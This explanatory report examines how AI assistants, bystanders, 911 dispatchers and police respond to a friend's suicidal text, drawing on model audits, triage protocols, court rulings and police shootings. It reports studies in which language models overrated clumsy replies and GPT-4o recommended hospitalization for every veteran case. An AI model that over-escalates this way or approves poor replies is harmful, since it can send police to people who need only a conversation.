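RAND's *AI Models Are Skilled at Identifying Appropriate Responses to Suicidal Ideation* (2025) points out that the researchers did not evaluate the models' direct interactions with suicidal people. Skill at judging replies would still be useful to a bystander who drafts a text to a suicidal friend and asks a model whether to send it. But the study itself, *Competency of Large Language Models in Evaluating Appropriate Responses to Suicidal Ideation*, reports that all three models tended to overrate replies. ChatGPT-4o rated 40 of the 48 replies as more appropriate than the experts did, Claude 39 and Gemini 36. A model with this bias might approve a clumsy message that an expert would have rejected. These models are from 2024, and newer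 ones may not have this bias.

Other researchers asked models to judge how much danger a person was in. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, a 2026 review, describes a study by Lauderdale and colleagues that compared ChatGPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Gemini with mental health care providers on cases involving military veterans. The chatbots underrated the most acute cases and overrated the least acute ones. GPT-4o recommended hospitalization for every veteran.

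This test resembles the bystander's question more than most of the audits do, because the model had to decide how much intervention another person needed. If current assistants treated a friend's text the same way, they would recommend an emergency response for nearly everyone. That is only a hypothesis, because GPT-4o is an old model and a veteran's case file contains far more than one text message. Still, the result is the clearest sign in this literature that an assistant can err by recommending too much intervention, which few of the other tests would have detected.

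### What counts as a referral

The audits differ widely in how they record advice to get help.

| Audit | What the researchers tested | Person in crisis | How they recorded advice to get help |
|---|---|---|---|
| McBain and colleagues | Three chatbots, late 2024 | Varies, and includes a friend | In nondirect answers only: help suggested, hotline number given |
| Campbell and colleagues | Several chatbots, 2023 and 2024 | A friend | Hotline number, 988, further resources |
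| Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues | Five models | The user | One score for the whole answer |
| Cantor and colleagues | Five models by two routes, March 2026 | Same questions as McBain | No separate record, only direct or nondirect |
| Liao and colleagues | Eight app configurations, 2026 | The user | Broad protective behaviors, such as "alert triage and referral" |
| Nepal and colleagues | 17 chatbots, September 2026 | The user | Any person or service; type recorded but not analyzed |

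Nepal and colleagues came closest to separating the services. During the conversations, an AI model sorted each referral into professionals, crisis lines, emergency services, friends and family, or being near another person. Its instructions grouped 911, emergency services, ambulances and emergency rooms under one label, "emergency." For the friend in the example, advice to call an ambulance, drive him to a hospital, or ask for a welfare check would probably all get this label, although only the welfare check is a request for police. Crisis teams had no label of their own, and the model could have filed them under professionals, crisis lines or emergency services.

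The published results omit even this rough breakdown, so they don't show how often the chatbots named 911 rather than a crisis line, let alone how often they named the police. A second AI model coded the type of service again after the conversations, and a team member coded a sample of 100 replies by hand for comparison. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two coders agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they agree completely. They analyzed only items that scored above 0.60, and the type of service scored 0.54, so they excluded it.

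Neither a bystander who reads "call 911" nor a researcher who codes the reply can tell from those words who will come. To distinguish advice to get an ambulance from advice to get the police, an audit has to record what the assistant tells the bystander to ask for and whether it mentions that officers may come anyway. Such a count is feasible, since researchers have measured how often models recommend calling the police over footage from home security cameras, but nobody seems to have done one for questions about a friend's alarming text message.

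Most of the schemes also check only whether a response does too little. MindSite News' *Chatbot Safety* (2026) describes a pop-up with 988 or Crisis Text Line as the "gold standard" for a safe response to anyone who seems at risk. Stamatis and colleagues warn that judging safety solely by whether a reply contains a hotline can be misleading, because a person may mention suicide without being in immediate danger. Their review of 20,000 real conversations with Ash nevertheless counts a case as a failure when the user received no crisis resources, and it does not count excessive responses.

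The review *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* describes common recommendations for clinicians whose young patients disclose suicidal thoughts. These include assessing how severe and how imminent the risk is, and connecting those at high risk to emergency services. An audit based on that practice would mark an assistant down for recommending an ambulance when someone needed a long phone call, as well as for missing a real emergency. Liao and colleagues list nine harmful behaviors, but none covers an unnecessary emergency call. Nepal and colleagues would give an assistant full marks for its first reply if it answered every mention of suicide with "call 911 now," whether the user had a plan for that night or only a passing wish not to wake up.

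## Telling a medical emergency from suicidal thoughts

A bystander can assess the friend's situation by working through five questions in order of urgency and stopping at the first answer that warrants a 911 call.

1. Has he already harmed himself? Then he needs medical treatment, which no counselor can give over the phone. He may feel well for a while and still be in danger, so his own view of the injury doesn't settle much. The bystander should call 911 before doing anything else.
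2. Is he about to? If he says he will act tonight and has what he needs beside him, people have to reach him first. This is a 911 call too, and until they arrive he needs someone with him or at least on the phone.
3. Does he have a plan and the means? If he has neither, a conversation with a counselor is usually the right help. If he has both but doesn't intend to act now, he needs a counselor tonight, someone to stay with him, and the means out of his reach.
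4. Is anyone else in danger? If he is threatening people, or has a weapon and others are in the home, the bystander should call 911 and expect police. A neighbor shouldn't go in.
5. Can anyone reach him? If nobody can, someone has to go to his door.

In the example, the friend has stopped replying, so the bystander can't ask him the other questions and has to start with the last one.

### Questions a friend can ask

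Clinicians often assess suicidal people with the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale. The Columbia Lighthouse Project, which promotes the scale, offers family and friends a short version of three to six questions in *The Columbia Protocol for Everyone*.

A pocket card from the Columbia Lighthouse Project (2022) gives a friend up to six questions to ask. The first two are whether the person has wished to be dead and whether he has actually thought about killing himself. If he has thought about killing himself, the friend also asks whether he has thought about how, whether he has had some intention of acting, and whether he has worked out a plan he meant to carry out. Whatever the earlier answers, the friend finishes by asking whether he has done, started or prepared anything to end his life.

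Any yes is a reason to seek mental health care. A yes on intention, a worked-out plan or preparations is a reason to get immediate help and stay with him until someone can evaluate him. But the card lists 988, 911 and the emergency room side by side, and the reader has to choose among them. The time limits are also easy to misread. *The Columbia Protocol Suicide Risk Assessment Tool* (2025), a version for nursing homes from the Center of Excellence for Behavioral Health in Nursing Facilities, limits the high-risk label on the last question to the past three months. The instruction to get immediate help has no such limit, so someone who read it literally would treat an attempt ten years ago as an emergency tonight.

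QPR (question, persuade, refer) is more a training course than a checklist. In one European trial, *Saving and Empowering Young Lives in Europe (SEYLE)*, teachers and school staff got a two-hour lecture and an hour of role-play. *Systematic review and narrative synthesis of suicide prevention in high-schools and universities* summarizes a 2008 randomized trial in which QPR training modestly raised staff members' own ratings of their knowledge and greatly raised their confidence that they could do the job. These results don't show that the people they helped were safer.

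Quinnett (2023), who founded the institute that runs QPR, concedes in *The Certified QPR Pathfinder Training Program* that QPR referrals also rely on mental health services that often don't exist, are short of staff, or know too little about suicide. And QPR requires the person to be able to talk. If the friend has already hurt himself, persuading him to accept a referral is the wrong first step.

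### Questions a 911 dispatcher asks

Dispatchers also have to tell a medical emergency from suicidal thoughts, and they have to do it by phone. In 2024, the International Academies of Emergency Dispatch (IAED), which writes scripts for 911 centers, released Protocol 41, a script for suicidal callers. *Protocol 41* (Clawson and Miko, 2026) reports that 447 agencies had begun training their staff to use the script by August 2026.

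*An EMD Milestone* (Fraizer, 2024) sets out the three levels in the script. "Imminent suicide potential" means the caller expresses intent and has the means to act at any moment. "Intending suicide" means he has a plan and a method but has not begun. "Suicidal ideation" means he has thoughts of suicide without an actual plan. The dispatcher first checks that the caller is alert, since a caller who isn't may already have harmed himself. The dispatcher then asks the caller directly whether he is thinking of killing himself, what he has done or plans to do, and whether he means to hurt anyone else. The dispatcher also coaches him to move away from anything dangerous.

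*A Year of Hope With Protocol 41* (Murray, 2025) reports on 526 of these calls from 27 centers. Dispatchers put about half of them at the lowest level, which typically means a transfer to 988 or a similar service. Half the callers said they had a plan, and nearly 29 percent of the calls involved weapons, but only 7 percent of callers said they were thinking about injuring someone else. Dispatchers took a little over two minutes on average to sort a call. IAED published these figures about its own product, and most of the centers using the script had not contributed data. Still, the figures suggest that many people who call 911 about their own suicidal crisis need neither police nor an ambulance.

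Protocol 41 is only for people calling about themselves, so none of this applies to bystanders. For a call about someone else, dispatchers use an older script, Protocol 25. According to IAED's *Proceed With Caution*, its first two key questions are whether the person is violent and whether they have a weapon. A bystander who expects to describe a friend's despair will therefore first have to answer questions about how dangerous the friend is. If the bystander doesn't know, saying so is better than guessing.

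Centers that don't use IAED's scripts may follow other schemes. NENA (2025), the association for 911 professionals, includes a sample scheme with four levels in its standard for cooperation between 911 and 988. Both this sample and the Columbia card leave much undecided.

| What the bystander knows | Columbia card | NENA's sample scheme |
|---|---|---|
| He has thoughts of suicide, but no plan or means | Seek mental health care | Refer to 988 or a local service |
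| He has a plan and access to a weapon | Immediate help if he means to carry it out: 988, 911 or an emergency room | 988 or responders, depending on local policy; responders at once if the danger is escalating |
| He is attempting suicide now | Immediate help: 988, 911 or an emergency room | Police, ambulance or fire crew without delay |
| He has stopped replying | No way to ask him | No level for this |

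The two largely agree on the most and least serious cases. In cases in between, a friend with the same suicide plan might get a counselor in one county and police in the next. Neither offers guidance for when a friend doesn't answer.

### How well anyone can predict suicide

Knowing how likely the friend is to die would help, but researchers have tried for decades to make such predictions, with poor results.

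Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, pooled 53 studies of algorithms that draw mostly on medical records. In the studies that followed people over time, the algorithms flagged 45 percent of those who later died by suicide and 5 percent of those who did not. At the suicide rate the team used, 700 in 100,000 patients, an algorithm would flag 315 of the patients who die by suicide and miss 385. It would also flag about 4,965 of the other 99,300 patients, so about 6 percent of the 5,280 people flagged would die by suicide.

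How often a flag is right depends heavily on how common suicide is in the group. Spittal and colleagues calculate that a flag of about this strength would be right 0.1 percent of the time in the general population and about 17 percent of the time among people who have just left the hospital after harming themselves.

Older questionnaires do about as badly. According to *Risk Assessment Tools and Data-Driven Approaches for Predicting and Preventing Suicidal Behavior*, 5.5 percent of the people they labeled high-risk died by suicide over an average of more than five years, and most of the suicides occurred among people labeled low-risk, because that group was much larger.

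Kelly Posner, who developed the Columbia scale, is more optimistic. Quoted by NewYork-Presbyterian, she cites a Swedish study of 18,000 psychiatric emergency patients in which the screener "robustly" predicted death by suicide over a week, a month and a year. A screener can do this even if the great majority of people with high scores survive, as long as they die much more often than people with low scores. The study also looked at patients in psychiatric emergency care, so its results may not apply when a friend fills in the answers from a text message.

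In *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models*, Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2024) argue against judging predictions by the share of flagged people who die. They prefer a probability to a label of high or low risk, and would set the threshold for acting according to what the action involves. This approach seems right and matters a good deal for the bystander.

Let p be the probability that the friend needs emergency help now, H the harm that help would prevent if he does, and C the harm an unneeded visit would do if he doesn't. Sending someone makes sense when p × H is greater than (1 − p) × C, or p is greater than C / (C + H). If an unneeded visit does a fiftieth of the harm of a missed emergency, the threshold is 1 in 51, or about 2 percent, so it can be right to send help to someone who is probably fine. But C depends on who visits. A neighbor who knocks does almost no harm, so very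 weak evidence is enough to justify a knock. An armed officer can do much more harm, so sending one should require correspondingly stronger evidence.

Nobody can give the bystander a reliable value for p. The shortest period stated in the studies that Spittal and colleagues pooled was 30 days, but the bystander wants an estimate for tonight. Prediction is harder over shorter periods because fewer people die in them. No study seems to have measured how much a text like the friend's raises the probability.

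An assistant that hears only the bystander's account is in an even weaker position, but it can still ask about injuries, weapons and what the friend said he would do. A man's statement that he will act within the hour is a different kind of evidence from a pattern in his medical records, and responding to it doesn't require a prediction model.

Crisis counselors already work from second-hand accounts. 988 Lifeline's *Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy 2024 Supplemental Guide* (2026) allows a counselor to judge that someone is at imminent risk from what a third party reports. *Third-party callers to the national suicide prevention lifeline* (Gould, Lake and colleagues, 2022) covers 172 calls about people whom counselors judged to be at imminent risk, mostly relatives or friends of the caller. Because the study included only calls that counselors had already judged imminent, it can't show how often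 they were right, or how many worrying calls they judged less urgent.

### Five versions of the same evening

Each version starts with the same text, in which the friend writes that he cannot go on.

Suppose he texts again twenty minutes later that he has hurt himself. The bystander should call 911, ask for an ambulance, and give his address and exactly what he wrote. If there is no sign of a weapon, the neighbor with the key can go over and let the crew in. Advice to call 988 is a mistake here, because a counselor can't treat him and the bystander would reach the same 911 dispatcher a few minutes later. When someone reports another person's attempt in progress, NENA recommends that the 988 center transfer the caller to 911 to give the details directly.

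If he answers the phone, says he means to kill himself tonight, and mentions a weapon in the room, this also warrants a 911 call, ideally from a second phone or by a second person so that someone can keep talking to him. That person can ask him to go into another room, away from the weapon, as dispatchers do. The neighbor should stay at home. The police will almost certainly come, which carries its own risks, but a crisis team may refuse a call involving a weapon, and a counselor on the phone can't stop him from acting if he no longer wants to talk.

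In a calmer version, he picks up and says he has been thinking about suicide for weeks and has thought about how he would do it, but has no intention of acting and is glad somebody called. On the Columbia card, he has answered yes to the thoughts and no to intention, plan and preparations. He needs company, a counselor, and help making an appointment. He and the person who phoned him can call 988 together.

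Sending everyone to 911 does the most obvious harm in this case, because the man was talking and it was helping. 988 Lifeline (2024) lists costs of an unnecessary involuntary intervention that a frightened bystander may not think of, such as ambulance and emergency room bills and lost days of work. These can add to the money troubles behind some suicidal crises. A good dispatcher might undo the mistake by offering a transfer to 988. A draft procedure from Cal OES (2024), California's emergency services office, suggests doing this when someone calls about another person's suicidal thoughts and there is no immediate risk, but the bystander can't count on it in every county.

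He might also answer the phone sounding embarrassed and explain that he meant the divorce and can't face another meeting with the lawyers. The bystander should still ask him directly whether he has thought about killing himself and whether he has done anything to prepare. If he says no to both, there is no reason to call 911, and he needs 988 only if he would like to talk. People sometimes hide suicidal thoughts because they fear what will follow, so calling him again the next day is a sensible precaution.

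The case is harder when the man doesn't answer, it is after eleven at night, and the bystander has only one text to go on. He may be asleep or dying. Advising everyone in this position to call 911 would send police to the homes of many men who have gone to bed. If the bystander calls 988 instead, a counselor can help them think it through but can't talk to a man who doesn't answer. Bystanders may well not realize that 988 takes calls about someone else. Clawson and Miko cite a poll from the summer of 2026 in which 74 percent of Americans had heard of 988 but only 29 percent understood what it does.

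The bystander's best option is to start with the quick, harmless checks that OpenAI suggests to Trusted Contacts, which here means trying to reach him again and asking the neighbor to check on him. Meanwhile, the bystander may remember something that makes suicide seem more likely. A past attempt is a major reason for concern, since Saltz and Leibowicz name past behavior as the strongest predictor of suicide. So are a weapon at home, recent talk of a plan, and a text that reads like a goodbye. If any of these applies and no one can get to him within minutes, the bystander should call 911.

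Without any of them, there is no evidence to guide the decision, including how many minutes of silence should count as an emergency. A 988 counselor can help at this stage, as long as the call doesn't delay the visit. If the quick checks fail and nobody nearby can go, asking 911 to send someone is probably still right. The chance that he is hurt may be small but is not negligible, and only someone at his door can rule it out.

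The bystander should tell the dispatcher why the visit is needed, because people request welfare checks for many reasons unrelated to suicide. Sonoma County, California, publishes a script for relatives making this call. It includes the time of the last contact, whether that was by phone or in person, whether the person lives alone, and whether they have attempted suicide before. If the person texts back before anyone arrives, the bystander should call the dispatcher back to say so.

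## What happens after a 911 call about a suicidal person

Suppose the neighbor with the key is away, and the bystander in the example calls 911. The dispatcher first needs the friend's address. A 911 call goes to a center near the caller's phone, so a bystander in another city has to ask for a transfer or look up the number for the friend's local police.

The dispatcher then asks what has happened and whether the friend is violent or has a weapon. The dispatcher uses the answers to choose a call type, such as "welfare check" or "family disturbance," and a priority, which together largely determine who goes. The officers get the call type and some short notes. They usually don't hear the call, so they may not know what the notes leave out unless someone tells them at the scene.

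The U.S. Supreme Court's *Case v. Montana* (2026) describes one such call in unusual detail. William Case, who lived in a small Montana town, phoned his former girlfriend in September 2021 and said he was going to kill himself. She tried to talk him out of it. She heard a click like the cocking of a gun, and when she said she would call the police, he said he would shoot them too. Then she heard a pop, followed by silence. She called 911 and drove to his house. Three officers came to do "a welfare check on a suicidal male" and learned about the phone call from her outside the house.

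The officers knew that Case drank heavily, had threatened suicide before, and had once seemed to try to provoke police into killing him. They sent for their chief, knocked, and shouted through an open window. Inside they could see an empty holster and a notepad they took for a suicide note. About 40 minutes after arriving, they went in with long-barreled guns and a ballistic shield. Case was hiding in a bedroom closet. When he threw open the closet curtain with something black in his hand, an officer shot him in the abdomen. Police found a handgun in a laundry basket next to where he had stood. Case recovered, and a jury convicted him of assaulting a police officer.

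His former girlfriend asked for help because he was suicidal, and he ended up with a bullet wound and a criminal conviction. She was still right to call, since as far as she knew he was bleeding to death.

### Why asking for an ambulance can still bring police

A caller can ask for an ambulance and say that the suicidal person doesn't need the police. The dispatcher may send officers anyway to make the scene safe for the crew, because neither the caller nor the dispatcher knows what the crew will find inside. The crew may also need police if the person refuses to go with them.

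If the caller mentions a weapon, the police usually take charge, even where other help is available. In Irvine, California, in July 2026, firefighters and an unarmed crisis team stood nearby while police negotiators dealt with a man holding a knife, according to the Irvine Police Department's *Officer Involved Shooting of Armed Man Under Investigation in Irvine* (2026).

Officers often keep their distance, at least at first, when a caller mentions a gun. In Woodland, California, a mother called 911 because her son was suicidal and had a rifle. CBS News' *Woodland police release bodycam footage of September deadly shooting of armed man* reports that officers tried to reach him by phone and a negotiator got through twice. He fired several shots, first inside the house and then out of the front door. More than an hour and a half after his mother's call, he came out with a handgun, and police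 killed him.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor warns in a separate opinion in *Case* that a gun in the house can also make officers more forceful. She cites a 2025 Gallup figure that 42 percent of Americans live in a household with a gun, so many callers could truthfully answer yes if a dispatcher asked whether the person has one, even if it is locked in a cabinet. Saying where the gun is gives officers a much better idea of the danger than a plain yes.

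If the person has a knife, officers may get much closer before they see it, and then have only seconds to react. In Arlington, Texas, in September 2026, police entered a suicidal man's bedroom, and he pulled out a large knife. The police chief said this made it a deadly force situation, according to FOX 4's *Arlington police release bodycam video from fatal officer-involved shooting*.

Officers may also respond to a weapon that isn't real. KCBX's *SLO PD releases video of fatal police shooting* (2026) describes 911 calls about a man in San Luis Obispo, California, who was behaving erratically and holding what looked like a gun. One caller, who knew him, said he was having an episode and the gun was a toy. A minute later, the man was kneeling in front of a police car and pointing the object at officers, and one of them shot him dead. KCBX doesn't report whether the officers had heard what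 that caller said.

### What officers may do at the door

An officer may walk up to the friend's door and knock, as any private citizen may. But the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution bars unreasonable searches and seizures, and courts presume that entering a home without a warrant or consent is unreasonable. The Supreme Court has applied this rule to calls about suicidal people twice in recent years.

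The U.S. Supreme Court decided the first case, *Caniglia v. Strom*, on 17 May 2021. During an argument at their home in Rhode Island, Edward Caniglia put a handgun on the table and asked his wife to shoot him. She spent the night at a hotel, couldn't reach him by phone the next morning, and asked the police for a welfare check. They found him on the porch, where he denied being suicidal. The officers called an ambulance, and he agreed to go for a psychiatric evaluation after they allegedly promised not to take his guns. After he left, they entered the home and took two handguns.

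A lower court had approved this as "community caretaking," a phrase from a 1973 decision about a search of an impounded car. The justices unanimously rejected that reasoning, holding that non-criminal police work, such as assisting stranded drivers, does not give officers a general license to enter homes. The Court left in place an older exception for emergencies. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote separately that officers may still enter without a warrant when they are reasonably trying to prevent a suicide.

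The Court ruled on that exception on 14 January 2026, in *Case*. Lower courts had disagreed about how sure officers must be that someone inside needs help. Case argued for probable cause, the standard police normally must meet when investigating a crime. Montana's highest court had used wording closer to reasonable suspicion, a lower standard for brief stops on the street. The justices unanimously adopted neither standard and held that officers may enter if they have "an objectively reasonable basis for believing" that someone inside is seriously injured or about to be. Officers may search only as far as the emergency and their own safety require.

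The Court found that the officers met this standard, given the phone call, the holster, the notepad and the lack of any answer. Case argued that the officers created the only real danger by going in, because he might provoke them into shooting him. The justices considered this risk but held that the officers did not have to leave him without help. Case had not challenged how the officers entered or what they did inside, so the Court did not decide whether shooting him was reasonable.

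Sotomayor agreed with the result but warned that going in won't always be reasonable when someone is suicidal, because the presence of police can make things worse. She suggested that officers might first talk to the person from a distance or by phone, ask relatives or neighbors to help, or bring in negotiators or mental health professionals. Her opinion doesn't bind other courts, but a lawyer could cite it to argue that officers should have tried calling before they forced a door.

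The example of the friend is harder than either of these cases because the officers would have one text message and a man who has stopped replying. UNC School of Government's *Case v. Montana Attempts to Clarify the Emergency Aid Exception* (2026) describes a similar case in which an anonymous caller reports an overdose, nobody answers the door, and there is a car in the driveway but nothing looks wrong. It concludes that the *Case* decision doesn't help determine whether officers may go in. In 2023 a federal appeals court ruled against officers in Kentucky who had forced their way into a home after a vague 911 call, when nothing at the scene suggested danger.

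Officers doing a welfare check may knock, look through the windows and leave without finding out whether the friend is alive. What the bystander tells the dispatcher can affect whether they go in, because "he said he had a gun, and then I heard a bang" gives them much stronger grounds to enter than "he isn't answering."

### How the visit can end

If the friend comes to the door and seems well, the officers may talk to him and leave. He may agree to get into an ambulance, although Caniglia's agreement shows how unclear consent can be when police are at the door. Or the officers may detain him for a psychiatric evaluation.

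Justice Samuel Alito noted in *Caniglia* that every state allows emergency psychiatric detention. The states differ on who can request it, what justifies it, and whether a judge has to be involved. The Supreme Court has not decided what the Fourth Amendment requires when police briefly detain someone to find out whether they are suicidal. According to *Warrantless Entry in Mental Health Emergency* (2026), a commentary in a psychiatry and law journal, the Montana court's ruling in the *Case* litigation requires officers to have probable cause once a welfare check turns into a seizure.

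The visit can also end in an arrest, an injury or a death. Three fatal police shootings in 2026 followed very different 911 calls.

### Arlington, Texas: someone in the home called

Jones's *Arlington police officer fatally shoots armed man during a mental health crisis* gives the police account of a shooting that followed a 911 call late on 17 September. The caller said that a man in the home was making suicidal comments and had access to knives. The caller met the officers at the front door and led them to the man's room. They heard yelling and got another family member out, and then one officer went in. The man, 56-year-old David Eversole, became upset and pulled out a large knife. The chief said that the officer began backing out and lowered his weapon, but that Eversole came toward him with the knife, and the officer shot him.

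Neither Jones nor FOX 4 quotes a relative. In the police video, a man who had met the officers at the door yells "less lethal" at them, apparently asking them to use something other than a gun. The chief stressed that this man was not an officer and had no known use-of-force training.

By the department's own account, Eversole pulled the knife only after an officer entered the room, and by then his relative was safe. The officers could have closed the door and talked to him through it, as Sotomayor suggests. But that would have left a suicidal man alone with knives, and they might have faced just as much criticism if he had used one. The law on forced entry hardly mattered because someone in the home had let them in.

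### Santa Ana, California: the family says it asked for a psychiatric team

On the night of 14 June, the fiancé of Jaden Michaca's mother called 911 about Jaden, who was 15. According to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Family of Santa Ana 15-year-old killed by police files legal claim* (2026), police say the man reported a family disturbance and said Jaden was under the influence of drugs and alcohol and was damaging property. Police say the caller also had a stab wound. The department told FOX 11 Los Angeles, for *Family of teen killed by Santa Ana police files legal claim*, that the call "was not dispatched as a request for mental health services." According to police, officers heard Jaden and his mother arguing behind a locked door, broke it open and found him holding a knife.

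In video that police released in July, he shouted repeatedly that he wanted to die, according to HuffPost Greece's *Σοκ στην Καλιφόρνια* (2026). The officers told him they were there to help. Police say he then moved quickly toward them with the knife.

Jaden's mother, Maribel Michaca, says she called 911 to get a psychiatric emergency response team. She says her fiancé got cut while trying to take the knife away, and that Jaden didn't mean to hurt him. In CBS News' *Family of Santa Ana 15-year-old shot by police files claim, demands justice*, she recalls shouting at the officers that her son was having a mental health crisis and begging them to use a Taser instead of a gun. A lawyer for the family says Jaden never stepped toward the officers. The family's legal claim alleges that officers fired seven or eight times without warning and that a bullet also injured his mother's hand, according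 to the Los Angeles Times' *Family says police fatally shot teen during mental health crisis* (2026).

The full 911 recordings should show who asked for what. The two accounts of the call could both be partly true if more than one person phoned, or if the family expected a crisis team without asking for one. Either way, the police treated the call as a report of violence in a home, which required a fast response, and broke down the door.

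The department already had information that might have changed the response. Police had visited the home several times and, according to the family's claim, had placed Jaden on numerous mental health holds. But the department says the officers who came that night didn't know about his mental health history. A caller can't assume that the officers who respond will know about earlier visits.

### Irvine, California: the man called for himself

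According to Irvine police, 20-year-old Daniel Meltvedt called them shortly before noon on 21 July and said that he had a knife, wanted to harm himself and might harm others. Negotiators talked with him in the street for more than an hour and urged him to drop the knife. Police said he then charged at an officer with the knife raised, and they shot and killed him. They also said the department had dealt with him several times before, and that its unarmed crisis team had been in touch with him since 2025. ABC7 Los Angeles' *Armed man shot and killed by Irvine police called 911* (2026) adds that one officer had minor injuries, which police didn't explain.

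His father, Erich Meltvedt, has said his son was autistic and had become agitated that morning after a frustrating exchange with co-workers. According to New Santa Ana (2026), a local site that summarizes other outlets' reporting, the father had agreed with his son that calling for help was the right thing to do, and now bitterly regrets it. He watched the standoff and says officers refused to let him go to his son and calm him. He also asks why a team in protective vests had to kill a young man with a small knife.

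The Irvine officers did much of what critics of the other two shootings wanted. They took their time, brought negotiators and had a crisis team at hand. But the crisis team stayed in the background. Police said the negotiators took the lead because Meltvedt was brandishing a weapon, according to New Santa Ana. Nobody can know whether his father would have calmed him or become another person for the police to protect.

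### Crisis intervention training and co-responder teams

Many American police departments give some or all of their officers crisis intervention training, an approach that began in Memphis in 1988. The usual course lasts about 40 hours and teaches officers to recognize mental illness, slow an encounter down, and take people to treatment instead of jail. In the full model, dispatchers know which officers have the training and send them to mental health calls.

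The evidence that crisis intervention training reduces police use of force is weak. *Effectiveness of Police Crisis Intervention Training Programs* (Rogers, McNiel and Binder, 2019), a review of the research, found that officers liked the training and believed they used less force after it. But it found little evidence of fewer arrests, fewer injuries or less force on objective measures. Compton and colleagues (2014) compared trained and untrained officers in Georgia, using the officers' own reports of their encounters. Trained officers more often took people to mental health services and less often arrested them, but the two groups mostly used similar levels of force. Officers who volunteer for the training may also already differ from their colleagues.

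The Arlington chief said all his officers go through this training. One death can't show that the training failed, since nobody can count the shootings it may have prevented. But a bystander who asks for a trained officer shouldn't expect that officer to come unarmed or to respond very differently once a knife appears.

There is little good evidence on whether co-responder teams reduce force either. Puntis and colleagues (2018) reviewed studies of these teams and found that they varied widely and that the research was too weak to establish how well they worked. A clinician can help only if she is on duty and arrives in time, and police may keep her back when there is a weapon.

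After a shooting, critics often point to the absence of a mental health worker. In *Experts question tactics, lack of mental health response*, Egitto (2026) interviewed two public safety experts about a fatal standoff in Arlington, Virginia, unrelated to the Texas case. They thought overly aggressive tactics and an apparent lack of mental health responders may have contributed to the death. Their suspicion is reasonable, but mental health responders were close by during the Irvine shooting.

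### What the caller can say

The bystander can make a police visit better informed, although not reliably safe. The most useful things to tell the dispatcher are:

- the friend's address and phone number, and how to get in without breaking the door
- exactly what he wrote or said, and when
- that this is a suspected mental health crisis, and whether a crisis team or a crisis-trained officer can come
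- whether he has a weapon in his hand, owns one that is put away, or may have one for all the bystander knows
- whether anyone else is in the home, and whether he has threatened anyone
- any diagnosis, disability or past experience with police that could make him slow to follow orders or frightened of officers

The phone number may be the most valuable of these, because it lets officers call him before they go in. The caller should ask for a crisis team early, before the dispatcher chooses a call type.

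The best evidence that such details matter comes from *Dispatch Priming and the Police Decision to Use Deadly Force* (2020), an experiment in which Paul Taylor put police officers through a simulated call where a man pulled a phone from his pocket. Officers were much more likely to shoot him if the dispatcher had told them, wrongly, that he seemed to have a gun. A caller who guesses that there is a weapon could therefore put the friend in danger. Failing to mention a real weapon would be worse, because the neighbor, the crew or the officers might walk in unprepared.

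That experiment doesn't show that mentioning mental illness makes officers gentler, and several real calls suggest that mentioning it may not be enough. In Richmond, California, in August 2025, a man told 911 that his brother had "mental issues" and could be heard pleading with his brother to put down a knife. Police say they were waiting for non-lethal tools, but they shot the brother a little over three minutes after they arrived, according to ABC7 News' *Richmond police release 911 call, bodycam video of fatal shooting*. Calls like this one become news because someone died, and there is usually no video to release when a caller's description of a friend's illness leads an officer to wait, phone the friend and talk him outside.

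## How often a police response ends in injury, death or detention

News reports of fatal shootings don't show how likely a police visit is to end in harm. Estimating that requires counts of the people police hurt and the visits they make, and no American agency has a complete count of either. The FBI asks police departments for use-of-force figures, but departments can decline. Newspapers and campaign groups keep the best counts of deaths, drawn mostly from local news stories. Estimates of the number of visits are much less reliable.

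When police go to someone in a mental health crisis, they kill the person perhaps once in every 25,000 to 200,000 visits. They use lesser force far more often. Detention for a psychiatric evaluation is probably more common still, but researchers have measured it least.

### What the death counts include

The Washington Post recorded fatal shootings by on-duty police officers from 2015 to the end of 2024 and noted whether the person killed had shown signs of mental illness. MindSite News' *Police Often Use Force on Black People* reports that 2,053 of those killed had shown such signs, or about 205 a year. The Post counted them regardless of why police were there, so the total would include a man with schizophrenia whom officers shot during a robbery. It excludes deaths from Tasers or physical restraint. MindSite News describes the 2,053 in one place as people with signs of mental illness and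 in another as people "experiencing a mental health emergency," which is a much stronger claim.

The largest count for 2025, after the Post had stopped, is in *U.S. Police Violence in 2025* (2026) by Campaign Zero, a group that works to end police violence. The group found that police killed at least 1,314 people that year, 5 percent fewer than in 2024. One in five of them, 260 people, had shown symptoms of a mental or behavioral health problem other than drug or alcohol use. In 231 of those cases, police were responding to a call for service. Campaign Zero uses that term for any request from the public, even a burglar alarm, so not all 231 people had been reported to be in crisis.

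The nonprofit Mapping Police Violence Inc. does try to isolate deaths that followed calls about a crisis. It is separate from Campaign Zero, which calls its own database "Mapping Police Violence." Davis Vanguard's *Mapping Police Violence* (2026) summarizes the nonprofit's annual report, which counts at least 1,201 people killed by police in 2025, 116 of them after reports of erratic behavior or a mental health crisis. An earlier edition of the report labels this category "Mental Health/Welfare Check," so it should include the kind of visit a worried friend requests.

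The two totals differ mainly in vehicle deaths and nearly match on shootings. *Police Violence* (2026), a page from the commercial site Security.org, breaks down the smaller total and lists 1,131 deaths from gunshots and 20 from vehicles. Campaign Zero's percentages work out to about 1,143 deaths involving gunfire and 105 involving vehicles. Its vehicle figure is higher because it includes, for example, drivers who die trying to evade police stop sticks in a chase.

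The figure of 116 probably undercounts people in crisis who died after someone called for help, because it depends on how the caller or the police described the problem. Santa Ana police treated the call about Jaden Michaca as a family disturbance. Mapping Police Violence has a separate category for domestic disturbances, with 88 deaths in 2025, and some of those people may also have been in a mental health crisis. MindSite News' *18 Seconds, 16 Shots* reports that Chicago officers often left the person's mental state out of their force reports, even in cases that the press had linked to mental health.

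### Why published shares range from a tenth to a third

A quarter of the people police kill have a mental illness, but a much smaller share die after someone calls about a crisis. In *Mental and behavioral health characteristics among individuals injuriously shot by police*, Ward, Fix and colleagues (2025) reviewed public reports on 10,615 people whom American police shot and injured or killed from 2015 to 2020. The reports described mental health symptoms or substance use in 23 percent of cases (2,454 people). Police were responding to a suicidal or behavioral health crisis in 631 of the 10,615 shootings, about 6 percent. Adding welfare checks brings the share to 7 percent. Many of the others with symptoms met police through a domestic disturbance (450 people) or a traffic stop (199).

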